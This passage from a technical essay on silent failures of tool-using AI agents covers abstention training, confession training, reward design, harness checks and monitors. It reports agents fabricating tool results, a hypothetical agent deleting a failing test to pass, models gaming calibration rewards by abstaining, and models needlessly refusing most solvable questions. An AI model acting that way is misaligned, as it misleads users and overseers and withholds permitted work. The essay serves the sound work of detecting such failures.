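The last row assumes that both models would give the same answers under the stricter rule. A model that knew about the penalty might decline more often.

Leaderboards have begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted, but only slightly. In the October version of its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to not hallucinating on this test and 10% to accuracy on it.

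### Training on tasks that always have an answer

Lv and colleagues studied whether agents stop when a tool breaks, which is different from declining an obscure factual question. They trained their own agents, which let them control what the agents had seen. They built an artificial map database with 12 tools for looking up phone numbers, coordinates, distances and ticket prices, and gave the places random names so that no model could answer from memory. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways.

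One copy learned by imitating successful runs. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a right answer and 20% for the correct format. Every training task had an answer. In the test, a tool the agent needed returned a fatal error, and no other tool could replace it.

The imitation-trained agent behaved as if the error were a normal result. In one run it wrote that it had calculated the distance with the tool, and gave 10,343.2 metres. The agent trained by reinforcement learning noticed the error. It wrote that the tool seemed unavailable, proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters", and answered 10,000. In another run with the same error, it correctly replied that it could not calculate the distance.

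The agent's assumption of 10,000 metres is a borderline case of silent failure. The agent disclosed the assumption in its reply, but the marked field for its final answer contained only the number. A user whose harness passes on only that field would not see the disclosure.

Results on solvable tasks are consistent with this. In these tasks, the experimenters broke one tool but supplied a working substitute. The table shows the share of right answers over the whole test set, averaged across three choices of broken tool.

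| Training | No fault | Tool reports an error | Tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 81.8% | 55.3% | 55.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.2% | 67.7% | 62.5% |

An explicit error message helped the imitation-trained agent no more than an empty response did. The other agent made some use of the message but still lost more than 20 points.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. In the successful examples, every tool response confirmed the previous action, so an agent that copied them did not need to read the responses closely. In reinforcement learning, ignoring an error usually led to a wrong answer and no reward. But no training task rewarded a refusal, so the agent learned to give some answer even when it had detected that its tool had failed.

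### Adding unsolvable cases

Before this training, the model refused in 12.2% of the cases with a fatal error. After 800 steps of imitation training on successful runs alone, it refused in only 0.2%, so the training had removed most of the little caution it had.

To restore it, Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the training examples in one of three ways. Some examples contained an unexpected but recoverable response, such as a message to use another tool, followed by the right correction. Others contained a fatal error followed by a refusal. In the rest, the tools had new names and reworded descriptions. After 800 steps of training on this mixture, the agent refused in 99.6% of the fatal cases.

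When the error message named a substitute tool, the agent's accuracy was 5.3% below its normal level, compared with 45.3% below after ordinary imitation training, so it had not simply learned to refuse whenever a tool reported a problem. The refusal rate was 90.4% when 20% of the examples were altered and 96.4% when 40% were, so the exact share mattered less than including altered examples at all.

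It is unclear how far this result generalizes. The model was a small one from 2024, with 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were short lookups in one artificial world, where it was a plain fact that no other tool could do the job. In a real company, an agent that loses access to a database may find the same figure in a report or ask a colleague, so it must judge whether the task is really impossible.

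The test also resembled the training. Lv and colleagues kept the test's specific variations out of the training data, but both sets contained fatal tool errors. When they replaced the distance tool with a real map service and retrained both kinds of agent, the agents still rarely refused, so the problem is not limited to the artificial database. However, they did not test the remedy with the real map service. The study is good evidence that an agent can learn to stop at a kind of dead end it has practised, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to stop at dead ends in general.

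### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

The bias towards answering seems to extend to much larger models. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), a broader benchmark, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues combined 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at recognising when to abstain. Additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, on which developers train reasoning models most heavily.

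Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less when they wrote down their reasoning. That is consistent with the *AbstentionBench* result, because *AbstentionBench* measured the effect of the training that produces reasoning models. That training typically uses problems with a known answer and rewards the model for reaching it. Writing out the steps can help an agent notice that information is missing, but the training teaches it to answer anyway.

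The benchmark tests question answering rather than tool use, and its models are more than a year older than current ones. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that at least one recent model rarely guesses at facts, so reluctance to abstain is not a fixed property of large models.

Developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" *r*, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above *r*. Such a reward has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, mainly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off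 between wrong answers and unanswered questions.

### Rewarding a confession

Developers can also leave the task reward unchanged and train the model to admit afterwards what went wrong. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, December 2025). After the model gave its main answer, they asked it for a separate report on how well it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

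Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the test that fails. If the grader of the main task misses this, the agent gets the full reward. Under ordinary training, it could lose that reward by admitting the deletion in its main answer. In a separate confession, it loses nothing by admitting the deletion, but it risks losing the reward for the confession if it falsely denies it.

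The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on situations unlike those in its training, including made-up facts, ignored instructions and attempts to trick the grader. When the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession. On average across tests designed to provoke such behaviour, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

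That figure counts all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it does not show what share of its failures the model confessed to. That share would be about 91% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in 10%. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so part of the benefit probably came from simply asking for one.

A confession makes a failure loud only if the harness requests one every time and sends it to someone who can act on it. A model also cannot confess to an error it has not detected, such as the shop's short list.

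### Too many refusals

An agent that refuses every task never fabricates, so a high refusal rate proves little by itself. Lv and colleagues calculate their refusal rate only on unsolvable tasks. Most tasks in ordinary work are solvable, and even a small tendency to refuse them can outweigh the benefit of refusing unsolvable ones.

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 runs are impossible and that, before training, the agent reports a wrong result in each. At $500 per wrong result, these runs cost $5,000. After training, the agent refuses all 10, but it also refuses 2% of the 990 solvable runs, or about 20. At $50 each, the 30 refusals cost $1,500. Training therefore saves $3,500, even though two thirds of the refusals are needless. The saving disappears once the agent refuses about 9% of the solvable runs.

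The objection is therefore sound, but it concerns the amount of caution, which a developer can measure. A test needs both unsolvable tasks and solvable ones that look suspicious, and it should report needless refusals separately. A stated threshold like that of Kalai and colleagues would also let a bank and a hobbyist use the same model with different levels of caution.

An agent that should not answer can refuse, ask for clarification or pass the task to a more capable agent. *Distributed Agent System* (Yu, Chen and Li, 2026), a proposal for teams of industrial robots and other machines, argues that training should treat these as separate actions. The reward would weigh the value of a finished task against the computing used, the mistakes made and the human help needed. An agent missing a detail could then ask for it rather than give up. The proposal is plausible, but it includes no experiments.

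### Learning to please the grader

Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, which may differ from what the developer wants. A model can learn to use phrases that sound honest, or to earn the reward for honesty without doing the task.

An invented reward shows how this can happen. A developer wants a model to be both right and well calibrated, so each task earns

y − 2(c − y)²,

where *c* is the confidence the model states and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 30% chance of success that tries its best and honestly states 0.3 earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 on average. If it writes "I don't know" and states a confidence of 0, it earns exactly 0. It therefore does better not to try any task on which its chance is below 50%. If the factor of 2 is changed to 1, an honest attempt earns *p*² on average, which is never below zero, and the advantage of not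 trying disappears.

Models do find such gaps. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared rewards that let a model gain from a deliberate wrong answer with rewards that don't. Under two rewards that allowed this, accuracy fell in nearly all the models, and less accurate models generally abstained more. The researchers conclude that the models abstained mostly as a way to be wrong on purpose. Rewards that didn't allow it generally reduced abstention.

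A user may want an agent to abstain from a task when it has a 30% chance of success. The invented reward is flawed because its 50% threshold follows from a number the developer chose for another purpose. A developer can find some flaws of this kind by working out in advance which behaviour would get the highest reward.

That calculation does not help when the grader makes mistakes. Confession training avoids one conflict by separating the two rewards, but it still depends on a grader that can tell an honest confession from a false one. A model that hides an error the grader cannot see earns the same reward as a model that made no error. The method therefore assumes that the truth is easier to produce than a convincing lie. The OpenAI researchers found some support for this assumption, especially for serious misbehaviour.

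### Faults the training left out

Lv and colleagues also trained agents with only one kind of altered example at a time, and these agents mostly learned to handle the kind they had seen. Agents trained on recoverable errors refused in 1.7% of the fatal cases, and agents trained on renamed tools refused in 2.1%. Agents trained on fatal errors refused in 99.2%, but they handled the other changes much worse than agents trained on all three kinds.

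A developer can add more kinds of fault, but only those that somebody has thought of. The shop's short list is especially difficult because it leads to silent ingestion. The agent sees no reason to abstain, so a reward for abstaining has no effect.

Training can teach the agent to request the second page, although it cannot make a list cut off at 100 orders look different from a complete list of 100. If training includes both kinds of list, an agent that never requests that page would get the total wrong whenever the list is cut off. Even an ordinary reward for correct answers would therefore favour requesting it, as long as any penalty for the extra request is small.

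This would teach the agent the useful habit of requesting every page of a list. But if the next update changed the order amounts from dollars to cents, the agent would still retrieve all 480 records and report a total of $2,400,000, which is 100 times too high.

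## Can the software around the model make failures visible?

An agent that has learned to fetch every page of orders will still report a $24,000 total as $2,400,000 if the amounts arrive in cents. The harness can block that figure without the model's help, for example by refusing to deliver a total more than ten times as high as any earlier month's. The shop then gets no total instead of a wrong one. The agent then has stronger failure semantics than the model, but how much stronger depends on what the harness checks and where.

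### Checking at the end

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark considered a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The file can be damaged on the disk, in memory, on the network or by a mistake in the copying software. A designer could make every step more reliable, but even a perfect network would not prevent damage from a faulty disk. They therefore recommended a check at the end. The receiving program reads the file back from its disk and computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents. The transfer counts as complete only if this number matches the checksum of the original.

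Saltzer and colleagues also describe a network at MIT that verified a checksum on each hop between gateway computers, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes in roughly every million while copying data internally, where no checksum applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

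An HTTP 200 status code, like a checksum on one hop, confirms only that the exchange worked. Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about acknowledgements. A network can confirm that it delivered a message, but only the receiving application can confirm that it acted on the message, which is usually what the sender wants to know.

Early checks are still useful. Without them, a long file sent over a poor network would repeatedly fail its final check. An agent's run also goes better if the harness finds an error at step 2 rather than step 50. Checks on each tool call make the final check fail less often, but they do not replace it.

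Hardware designers use a related idea in self-checking components, which combine a part that computes with a part that tests the output and signals errors. Schneider's paired processors work this way. The testing part can be much simpler than the part it tests. For example, a few lines of code can compare two order counts even though they couldn't write a sales report. But the testing part needs information that the fault has not affected, which the monitor of Kaynar and colleagues lacked after partial results.

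### From schema checks to reading back

The weakest common check compares the form of a tool call or response with a schema, a definition of the required fields and their types. It catches a missing field, or text where a number belongs. Its overhead is also low. The validator that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested sends a call back to the model only if the call is invalid, which added 33% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on one benchmark and 47% on the other. But a schema check doesn't test whether a well-formed value is right, so it would pass all 100 of the shop's records, which are well formed.

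Limits on time, steps and cost catch calls that hang and agents that loop, but they don't catch quick wrong answers. When a limit ends a run, the harness has to report it. In some of the Magentic-One runs, the harness instead delivered an answer that no agent had produced.

A postcondition is a statement about the result that must be true after a call. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool a contract of the form

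{P} tool {Q},

where *P* must hold before the harness runs the tool and *Q* must hold for the result. The harness keeps a record of verified facts separate from the model's own text. If a result fails *Q*, the harness discards it, leaves the record unchanged and tries another tool. If no tool satisfies its contract, the run ends with a failure signal.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tools, both in full and with each half removed. Removing the postconditions, which check results, hurt GPT-5.2 more than removing the preconditions, which check requests. Its average success rate fell from 57.0% with the full system to 46.2% without postconditions and 52.5% without preconditions.

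The contracts rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on this benchmark, 17.6% before the call ran and 11.8% after. More than half of the rejections after the call were of empty responses with a success code. Rejecting these is often right, but an empty list is the correct response when a shop requests last month's sales and had none. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the harness discards a reply that New York is sunny and 72 degrees because the contract also requires the humidity, which the user did not ask about. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show how many of the rejected results were wrong.

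*ToolGate* also includes a proof sketch that every run keeps the record of facts consistent if all contracts are sound. In Powell's terms, the soundness of the contracts is an assumption whose coverage is unknown. A contract that requires "a list of orders, each with a positive amount" would accept the shop's short list.

After the agent writes data, the harness can read it back, as in the careful file transfer. If the agent says it entered a total in the accounts, the harness looks for that total there. This exposes a false success whether the agent never made the call or the accounting system dropped it. The check misses a wrong figure, because a mistaken $5,000 still matches the $5,000 the agent reported. It can also mislead if the reply comes from a temporary copy of the data rather than the database. And it misses a total entered twice unless the harness compares the number of rows before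 and after the write.

### Asking the service a second question

The strongest checks send extra queries to a tool and test whether its answers are consistent with each other. Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard around such checks after measuring how often public research APIs need them.

They tested 15 APIs with requests containing small mistakes of the kind an agent might make. Ten APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three APIs ignored a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo. Counting the six that cut pages short, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

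*SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs, calls an ignored filter a "silent drop" and notes that it returns a plausible superset of the right result. It also describes a "semantic downgrade", in which the caller weakens its request to fit the documented options. If the shop's agent needs unpaid orders over 30 days old but finds only a filter for "unpaid", it may request all unpaid orders. The service answers that request correctly, so no check on the service can expose the problem.

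SilentGuard's main check is a count identity. If *N* is the number of records that the service reports, then for any two conditions *A* and *B*,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

because every record that meets *A* either meets *B* or does not. The harness sends the two extra queries itself and repeats the test for each condition in the request, so a request with three conditions needs six extra queries.

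For the shop, *A* can be "placed this month" and *B* can be "paid". Suppose 300 of the 480 orders are paid and 180 are unpaid.

| Situation | Paid | Unpaid | Sum | Reported number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service works | 300 | 180 | 480 | 480 |
| The service caps every reply at 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| The shop really has 100 orders | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| The service omits the same 380 old orders from every reply | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

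The cap breaks the identity because the counts for the two groups add up to 200, while the count for all orders is 100. This happens whenever the true total exceeds the cap and each group contains at least one order. If customers had paid for all 480 orders, the harness would get 100 + 0 = 100 and miss the fault, so it is worth splitting the orders in more than one way.

The last two rows are identical, so the harness cannot distinguish a bad month from a service that consistently leaves out old orders. Dip and colleagues tested the general case with a service that inflated its counts but still satisfied the identity, and the check caught 2.8% of its wrong answers. To detect such a fault, a shop needs a second source, such as the number of transactions at its payment provider.

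The identity can break even when the service works. An order with a blank payment status may belong to neither group, and an order that arrives between two queries changes the total. The identity held in all 25 live queries to real APIs, but that is a small sample.

The harness can run other exact checks, depending on the request. To test a single filter, it can change the filter's value and check whether the count changes. This test exposed 26 of 28 ignored filter names. For a list, the harness can check that every record meets the conditions, that no record appears twice, and that the list's length matches the reported total.

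### Release, withhold or warn

SilentGuard distinguishes exact checks from learned ones. An exact check, such as the count identity, holds for any service that applies its filters correctly. A learned check is a pattern in earlier correct responses, for example that order amounts are always positive. It may fail on a correct response, such as the first refund.

When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result if it passes. If the new result also fails, the next step depends on how likely the check is to be wrong. The estimated false-alarm rate is zero for an exact check and 1/(*n* + 2) for a learned check that held on *n* clean examples. The harness withholds the value if this rate is 1% or less, and otherwise releases it with a warning. For example, a pattern seen in 20 responses has an estimated rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, so the harness only adds a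 warning. A learned check would need 98 clean examples for the harness to withhold a value, and none in the experiments had more than 52.

The harness also checks the agent's final answer to a counting question, accepting only a count from a query that passed. After rejecting two answers, it returns a message that the count cannot be determined.

Dip and colleagues tested this on 36 questions about how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The service returned only a count, so the agent could not inspect the records. They built six faults into the service, such as ignoring the last condition or adding one to the count, and each fault persisted however often the agent asked. Seven open models gave these results:

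| What the harness does with a failed count | Wrong answers with a fault (lowest and highest model) | Right answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% (32–87%) | 84.9% |
| Adds a warning | 70.1% (19–87%) | 86.3% |
| Adds a warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% (0–59%) | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% (0–4%) | 84.9% |

The warnings did affect the agents' replies. Average stated confidence fell to 0.43, compared with 1.00 on runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so those failures were not completely silent to someone who read the whole reply. Most models seem to have treated a number as the expected answer until the instructions allowed another kind, which fits the bias towards answering that training produces. Even with those instructions, the result depended heavily on the model.

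The improvement required both the extra queries and a harness that withheld counts based on their results. In a separate comparison, a language model judged whether each count was trustworthy, and its verdict was either given as advice or enforced by the harness. When the model saw only the request and the response, agents gave wrong answers in 71.7% of faulted runs with advice and 70.8% with enforcement. When it also saw the results of the extra queries, the figures were 71.2% and 6.1%.

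Three frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, needed the same protection. Withholding cut their wrong answers from an average of 70.2% to 0.5%, and they answered 98.1% of fault-free questions correctly. Warnings cut Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Terra's fell only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. A developer who tested only Sol would have thought warnings worked. When Dip and colleagues told the models to run the identity check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but the models answered only 20.4% of fault-free questions correctly, probably because they refused most of them.

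### Abstention instead of recovery

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers almost entirely by giving none. In the faulted runs, 95.8% ended without a count, and right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. (Some faults happen to leave a particular count unchanged, so an agent without protection is sometimes right.)

Dip and colleagues calculate from their measurements that if a quarter of all runs meet a fault, an agent without checks would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong, while one with SilentGuard would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. At the shop's costs of $500 for a wrong answer and $50 for an abstention, 1,000 tasks would cost about $116,000 without checks and $28,000 with them, though the saving shrinks if fewer runs meet a fault.

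The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the researchers had in mind when they designed the method. They later wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and right ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong counts came from faults that did not break the identity. With one of the new faults, the harness withheld all 36 counts even though 27 were right, because a broken identity proves that at least one reply is wrong, but that may not be the reply the agent needs.

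A harness that instead tries to calculate the right answer can itself fail silently on new faults. A variant of SilentGuard calculated answers by counting the records in another way. It gave 57.3% right and 3.0% wrong answers on the original faults, but on the new faults it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified. Users would probably trust these more than an ordinary wrong answer.

Missing records are a harder problem than wrong counts. In tests where agents had to list all matching records, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists on new faults from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. Inspecting the records that arrived can reveal one that doesn't belong, but can't show that others are missing. The shop's harness therefore has to request counts as well as inspect the orders it received.

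An agent can often recover when the fault is in its request. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs in which they had renamed one filter. With the SilentGuard harness, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and right answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. For the three frontier models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from a simple check against the API's published list of parameters, which on its own cut wrong answers to 21.0%. The harness stopped the faulty request before it ran and gave the agent a list of valid parameters so it could rewrite the request.

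This check has two gaps. Some APIs accept all conditions as one piece of text, so the harness cannot recognise a misnamed filter. On one of these, a gene database, 57% of answers were still wrong. The check also ignores parameter values. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. Changing the date and comparing the counts reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right.

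### What the checks cost

On the counting tasks, SilentGuard roughly doubled the time per faulted run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled token use, because agents kept looking for a count that would pass. The harness has to run every identity test to pass a correct result, which took 5.2 extra queries on average, but it can stop at the first broken identity when a result is wrong, which took 2.3. The extra queries may matter if a service charges per request or limits the number of requests.

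Many tasks have no invariant to test. Dip and colleagues examined 84 operations in the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 61 allow an exact check. These include all 43 searches and lists, but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single record by its identifier. Exact checks cover less of the rest of an agent's work, since they can't test a judgement such as "a collapse in demand".

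### Warnings that offer an alternative

When a check suggests a failure but doesn't prove it, the harness can let the agent decide what to do. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) learns patterns from clean runs of other tasks, much like SilentGuard's learned checks. When a result breaks a pattern, the harness passes the result to the agent with a note that names the broken pattern and the tools that could redo the step.

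They tested this on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with silent tool faults. Four models completed 10.9% of the tasks without the notes and 28.1% with them. The improvement came from the list of tools in the notes, since notes without the list did no better than no notes, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Adding more detail about what was wrong had no measurable effect.

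This doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of warnings in the counting tests, because a plain warning gives an agent no other way to finish its task. When Dip and colleagues added the names of other tools to their plain warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%. The two studies also measure different things. Agents in the ToolMaze tests still failed 230 of 320 tasks with the notes, and the completion rate doesn't show how many of those failures they admitted.

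Learned patterns also miss many faults. In the counting tests, they flagged only 3.5% of faulted runs, because a wrong count looks like a correct one. Panthi and Abdelfattah also modelled a set of faults on incidents in a real system, without considering which patterns their method can learn. The monitor detected about 46% of these faults. It caught 83% of those that broke a rule about structured values, such as a negative price, but only 22% of those inside plausible text.

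Even a note that the agent is free to ignore can do harm. Among 114 pairs of runs without any fault, 14 received a false warning. In five pairs only the run with notes succeeded, and in five only the run without them did. A false alarm might do more harm if it causes a result to be withheld. When Dip and colleagues tried withholding results using learned checks on 80 ToolMaze tasks, success was 32.1%, against 33.5% with a warning, a difference too small to settle the question.

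### Fallbacks that hide a failure

A harness can also cause silent failures by hiding a problem it has already detected. When its first choice fails, it may use a fallback, such as a stored figure or a cheaper model. This keeps the system running, but users may not learn that they are getting a substitute.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the incidents on which Panthi and Abdelfattah based their faults. They come from a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, which had 22 silent failures in eight weeks. In one, a component could not find a file it needed and ran without filtering for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the log. In another, a job that wrote a weekly review could not reach its model, so a simple text filter produced some leftover headings instead. The status file still recorded the result as written by a model, because the program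 always wrote that value. The output looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

Whether a result is marked as degraded should depend on what actually ran. The harness can set the mark when the fallback starts and attach it to the result, along with the source and date of the data. The result should also be structured so that the next program doesn't mistake a substitute for the real value. Suppose the order service is down and the harness substitutes last month's total. If it puts that total in the usual field and adds "substitute" in a new one, an older program will read the number and ignore the mark. If it leaves the usual field empty and puts the substitute elsewhere, the older program gets no number, and someone is likely to notice the problem.

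Error messages also need a separate channel from data. In Wu's system, a job stored the text of HTTP errors as research notes. The model that summarised the notes then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to its user. Redirecting diagnostic messages to the separate error output would have prevented this. Wu also labels each source with one of five credibility levels before it enters a model's input.

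The checks can also fail silently. For months, 67 of the system's checks did nothing, because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong place and recorded a pass when it found none. Another time, a summary reported that all invariants held because it counted failed checks but not crashed ones. A harness therefore needs a third result besides "passed" and "failed", for checks that did not run. It should treat a withheld permission the same way. Several of Wu's diagnostic tools returned nothing because the operating system had blocked them, and the assistant recorded this as normal.

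Wu now tests every new check by deliberately breaking what it protects and confirming that the check fires. This method exposed the 67 empty checks. It shows that a check works for the fault its author had in mind, but not that the system is safe. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and judged that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. These are one operator's judgements about one system, made with an AI assistant and no independent reviewer. People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something was wrong.

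## Which monitoring designs from distributed systems work for agents?

Operators of distributed systems, in which many computers provide one service, supplement the checks inside each program with monitors that run outside it. Engineers designed many of these monitors to detect crashes. These monitors can also watch agents, but some need changes because a failing agent often keeps running.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

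A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual arrangement, in which one process sends heartbeats and a second suspects that the first has crashed if none arrives within a set timeout. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a timeout of 30, the second process detects a crash after 20 to 30 seconds. A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog raises an alarm or restarts the program.

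Both designs assume that a failed program stops sending signals. A crashed program does, but an agent's heartbeat usually comes from the harness, which can keep sending it while the model loops or waits. A heartbeat shows that an agent is running, but not whether its output is right. For example, the shop's agent could send every heartbeat on time on the day it reports $5,000.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for more informative status reports. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat. A central server marks the agent as "unreachable" if the heartbeats stop, and as "stalled" if they continue but the work makes no progress. The format keeps an agent's health separate from the state of its task, so an agent waiting for a person's approval doesn't look like one that is stuck. A supervisor can overrule an agent's report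 about itself, which matters if an attacker has taken control of the agent. The protocol is a first draft. Developers will have to decide what counts as progress in each kind of task, since an agent can write new text at every step without advancing the task.

Agent tasks vary so much in length that a step limit is often a better watchdog than a time limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a search of 6,549 agent projects for loops that might never end. Manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects, and none had a firm limit. One program kept asking the model for a plan until it could parse the reply, and hid the parsing errors. The three harnesses that Iannillo and colleagues compared do set limits, of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps, but they let the model decide whether to retry a tool. An agent can therefore reach its limit by retrying one broken tool.

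A heartbeat system can even cause a silent failure. Wu's agent once saved notes about a finished task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. This accidentally switched on a procedure, triggered by any text in that file, that instructed the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed this code from outgoing messages, so users received no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

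### Failure detectors and levels of suspicion

A failure detector keeps a list of processes that it suspects have crashed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness requires a detector to eventually suspect every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it may suspect a process that is still working. Completeness is useless by itself, because a detector can achieve it by suspecting every process all the time. Similarly, an agent monitor that flags every answer catches every wrong one but doesn't distinguish them from the right ones.

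A slow process can look like a crashed one, so a detector will sometimes be wrong. If a heartbeat arrives from a process it suspected, the detector can withdraw the suspicion and allow that process more time in future.

When a monitor wrongly suspects that a process has crashed, a late heartbeat reveals the mistake, but no later signal does so when a monitor flags a correct total from an agent. To measure the monitor's accuracy, someone has to check a sample of the agent's results, including some that the monitor did not flag.

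Chandra and Toueg's completeness requirement is also too weak for agents because it only requires eventual detection. A monitor can meet it and still flag a wrong total after the shop has acted on it. Their algorithms for reaching agreement are a better model. These algorithms may stall if the detector keeps making mistakes, but the processes never decide on different values. A harness can follow the same principle by letting a suspicion delay an action but never trigger an irreversible one.

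Hayashibara and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a level of suspicion that rises while no heartbeat arrives:

φ = −log₁₀ P,

where *P* is the probability, estimated from recent heartbeats, that a working process would take even longer to send the next one. If only 10% of gaps last longer than the current one, φ is 1, and if only 1% do, φ is 2. A coordinator can stop sending new jobs to a process at a low level, give its unfinished jobs to others at a medium level, and remove it at a high level.

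The shop could apply the formula to the duration of its agent's runs. If 10% of earlier runs took more than 4 minutes and 1% took more than 15, φ reaches 1 after 4 minutes and 2 after 15. This works only while new runs resemble old ones, so the shop needs a separate history for each type of task and a new one after an update.

A monitor can also build up suspicion from what an agent does. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors on healthy runs to predict the measurements of the next step, such as which tool the agent calls and how long the call takes. The main monitor adds up its surprise at each step:

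Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ),

where *z* is the standardised prediction error and κ is an allowance for normal variation. If κ is 0.5 and every step has an error of 1, the score rises by 0.5 a step and passes a threshold of 2 at the fifth step, although no single step looks alarming.

In tests on real agent runs with injected faults, this monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the set of runs, but at most 20% of cases where an agent received the wrong document. When Dubey calibrated it on one agent model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. Recalibration on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. A model upgrade can therefore make such a monitor useless until someone recalibrates it.

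Simple rules did better than the monitors on some failures. The monitors missed runs that had stopped without an answer, but a five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven. In another test, code that recalculated the agent's total from the tool results caught 60% of failures, or 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call. It raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Dubey notes that catching plausible wrong values, such as the shop's $5,000, still requires an outside reference.

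Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that failed runs are usually longer than successful ones, so a detector can score well by detecting little more than length. Developers should compare a new detector with a rule that uses only run length.

### When the users see what the monitor misses

Huang and co-authors popularized the idea of gray failure in a 2017 paper. They explained it by "differential observability", meaning that the applications using a component encounter a problem that its failure detector doesn't detect.

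*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in ZooKeeper, a system that helps other programs coordinate. After a brief network problem, clients could no longer write data. ZooKeeper's own failure detection did not detect the failure because the leading server was still exchanging heartbeats with the others, but the programs that depended on ZooKeeper had many timeouts.

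Programs usually handle such errors without reporting them, for example by retrying or using a stored result. A system called Panorama automatically adds reporting code to programs, so that each one shares what it observes about the components it calls. In tests that reproduced 15 real gray failures, Panorama detected each in less than 7 seconds, while existing detectors found only one within 300 seconds. Panorama slowed the tested systems by less than 3%.

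Agents also work around errors without reporting them. If an agent gets an error from one tool and finds the answer with another, the user sees a successful run and the first tool stays broken. The harness should report tool errors even when the agent recovers. Programs and people that use an agent's results can report problems too. For example, an accounts system can report that it rejected an agent's invoice.

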